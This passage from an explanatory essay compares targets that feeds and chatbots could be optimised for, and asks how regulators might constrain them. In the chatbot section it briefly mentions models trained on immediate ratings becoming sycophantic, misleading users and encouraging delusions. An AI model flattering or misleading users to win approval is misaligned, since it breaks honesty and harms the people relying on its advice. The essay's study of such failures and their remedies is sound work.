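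Removing personalisation has a larger but mixed effect. In the 2020 election study with Meta, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some of about 23,000 Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook than those who kept the usual feed. The share of uncivil posts they saw fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from a low base. The researchers assigned people to the chronological feed, whereas the DSA only gives them the option, so the law's effect depends on how many choose it.

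### What else could a system optimise for?

**Stated preferences.** YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions in its recommendations. When researchers re-ranked Twitter posts by what people said they wanted, anger fell but attacks on the other side did not. The company has to run surveys, and people may use its product less. A company can game this target by choosing a question that will get kinder answers, such as "Did you enjoy this?" instead of "Was this worth your time?"

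Asking people the next day whether they regret what they watched gives more weight to their considered judgement. In an earlier Mozilla project, volunteers reported 3,362 YouTube videos that they regretted watching, and YouTube had recommended 71 per cent of them. The volunteers were not typical users, and the project didn't test a feed that minimised regret. The easiest way to game such a target is to survey only people who come back. If 100 of 1,000 users regret what they watched and quit, and 90 of the other 900 report regret, the company can publish a regret rate of 10 per cent when the true rate is 19 per cent.

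**Long-term value.** Google researchers led by Henning Hohnhold (2015) found that people who saw poor search advertisements learned to ignore advertisements in general. After measuring this, Google halved the number it showed on mobile phones, and the researchers expected this not to reduce long-term revenue. Targeting long-term revenue can thus help users at little or no cost to the company. But a company with that target would still count a habit users regret as value if the habit was profitable.

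**Agreement across groups.** X's Community Notes lets users add corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the original version, a model predicted each rating as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of the note's support, and its helpfulness score stays low. A note needs a score of about 0.40 to appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that posts gained 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appeared than they otherwise would have. But notes often arrive late, and most never appear.

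Community Notes selects corrections that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful, and ranking a whole feed this way would be a bigger step. Daily use barely changed in a six-month test of alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, which suggests that companies could afford it. A group could game the ranking by running accounts that pretend to disagree and then support the same post. The ranking would also favour bland posts and might push down unpopular but true ones.

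### Which of these could select a chatbot?

Immediate ratings are a poor basis for choosing between chatbot models, as OpenAI's withdrawn update showed. A company could instead ask a sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *RLHS*, showing raters simulated consequences of an answer before they judged it. Models trained this way misled users less than models trained on immediate ratings. For bookings or computer code, the company can check directly whether the ticket exists or the program runs.

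Delayed surveys are slower, and most people won't answer them. They also miss harm that the user doesn't recognise, such as a delusion that the chatbot has encouraged, so a company would still need separate tests for sycophancy.

Agreement across groups is a suitable target for contested public questions. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which drafts statements for groups that disagree, learned to predict which draft each member would prefer. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This target is little use when someone asks whether to leave her husband, because the views of strangers across the political spectrum don't show whether the advice is good for her.

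OpenAI says it is working on measures of long-term usefulness. A regulator could ask whether these measures have ever led the company to reject a model that would have brought more people back.

### Should a government choose the target?

Many people who accept that engagement is a bad target still don't want a government to choose a better one. An official who decides what a feed promotes gains influence over what people read. China's rules against addictive algorithms, for example, also require companies to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy". Officials know less about a product than its engineers do, and a target written into law might be obsolete within a year.

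A law can rule out some targets without prescribing one. Competition law forbids rivals to agree on a price but doesn't set the price, and warehouse quota laws leave employers free to seek more output. Similarly, a law could forbid companies to select a chatbot by how long children talk to it, and leave them free to use any other measure. This distinction weakens as the list of bans grows, because a ban on every measure of engagement would in effect require companies to use surveys.

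Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test that lets a platform optimise for any target as long as its feed passes. The regulator and the platform first agree what counts as a user's consent, such as following an account. From this they work out the feed the user would have had without the platform's filtering. They then compare what an extremely impressionable reader would learn from each feed, and the platform fails if the difference is too large.

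Cen and Shah prove that the cost to the platform can be low under certain conditions, because several different feeds may earn almost the same revenue. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, and someone has to decide how large a difference is too large. The test also concerns only what people learn, so a feed could pass it and still keep teenagers awake late at night.

The DSA Observatory suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that a company must show that its design doesn't exploit users. A company that selected a version of its app based on seven-day user returns would have to provide evidence that the extra visits benefited users. The burden would fall on the party that holds the test results and can run new tests cheaply. But a start-up with 3,000 users couldn't assemble two test groups of 6,300, so the burden would have to depend on a company's size, as the DSA's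 strictest duties already do.
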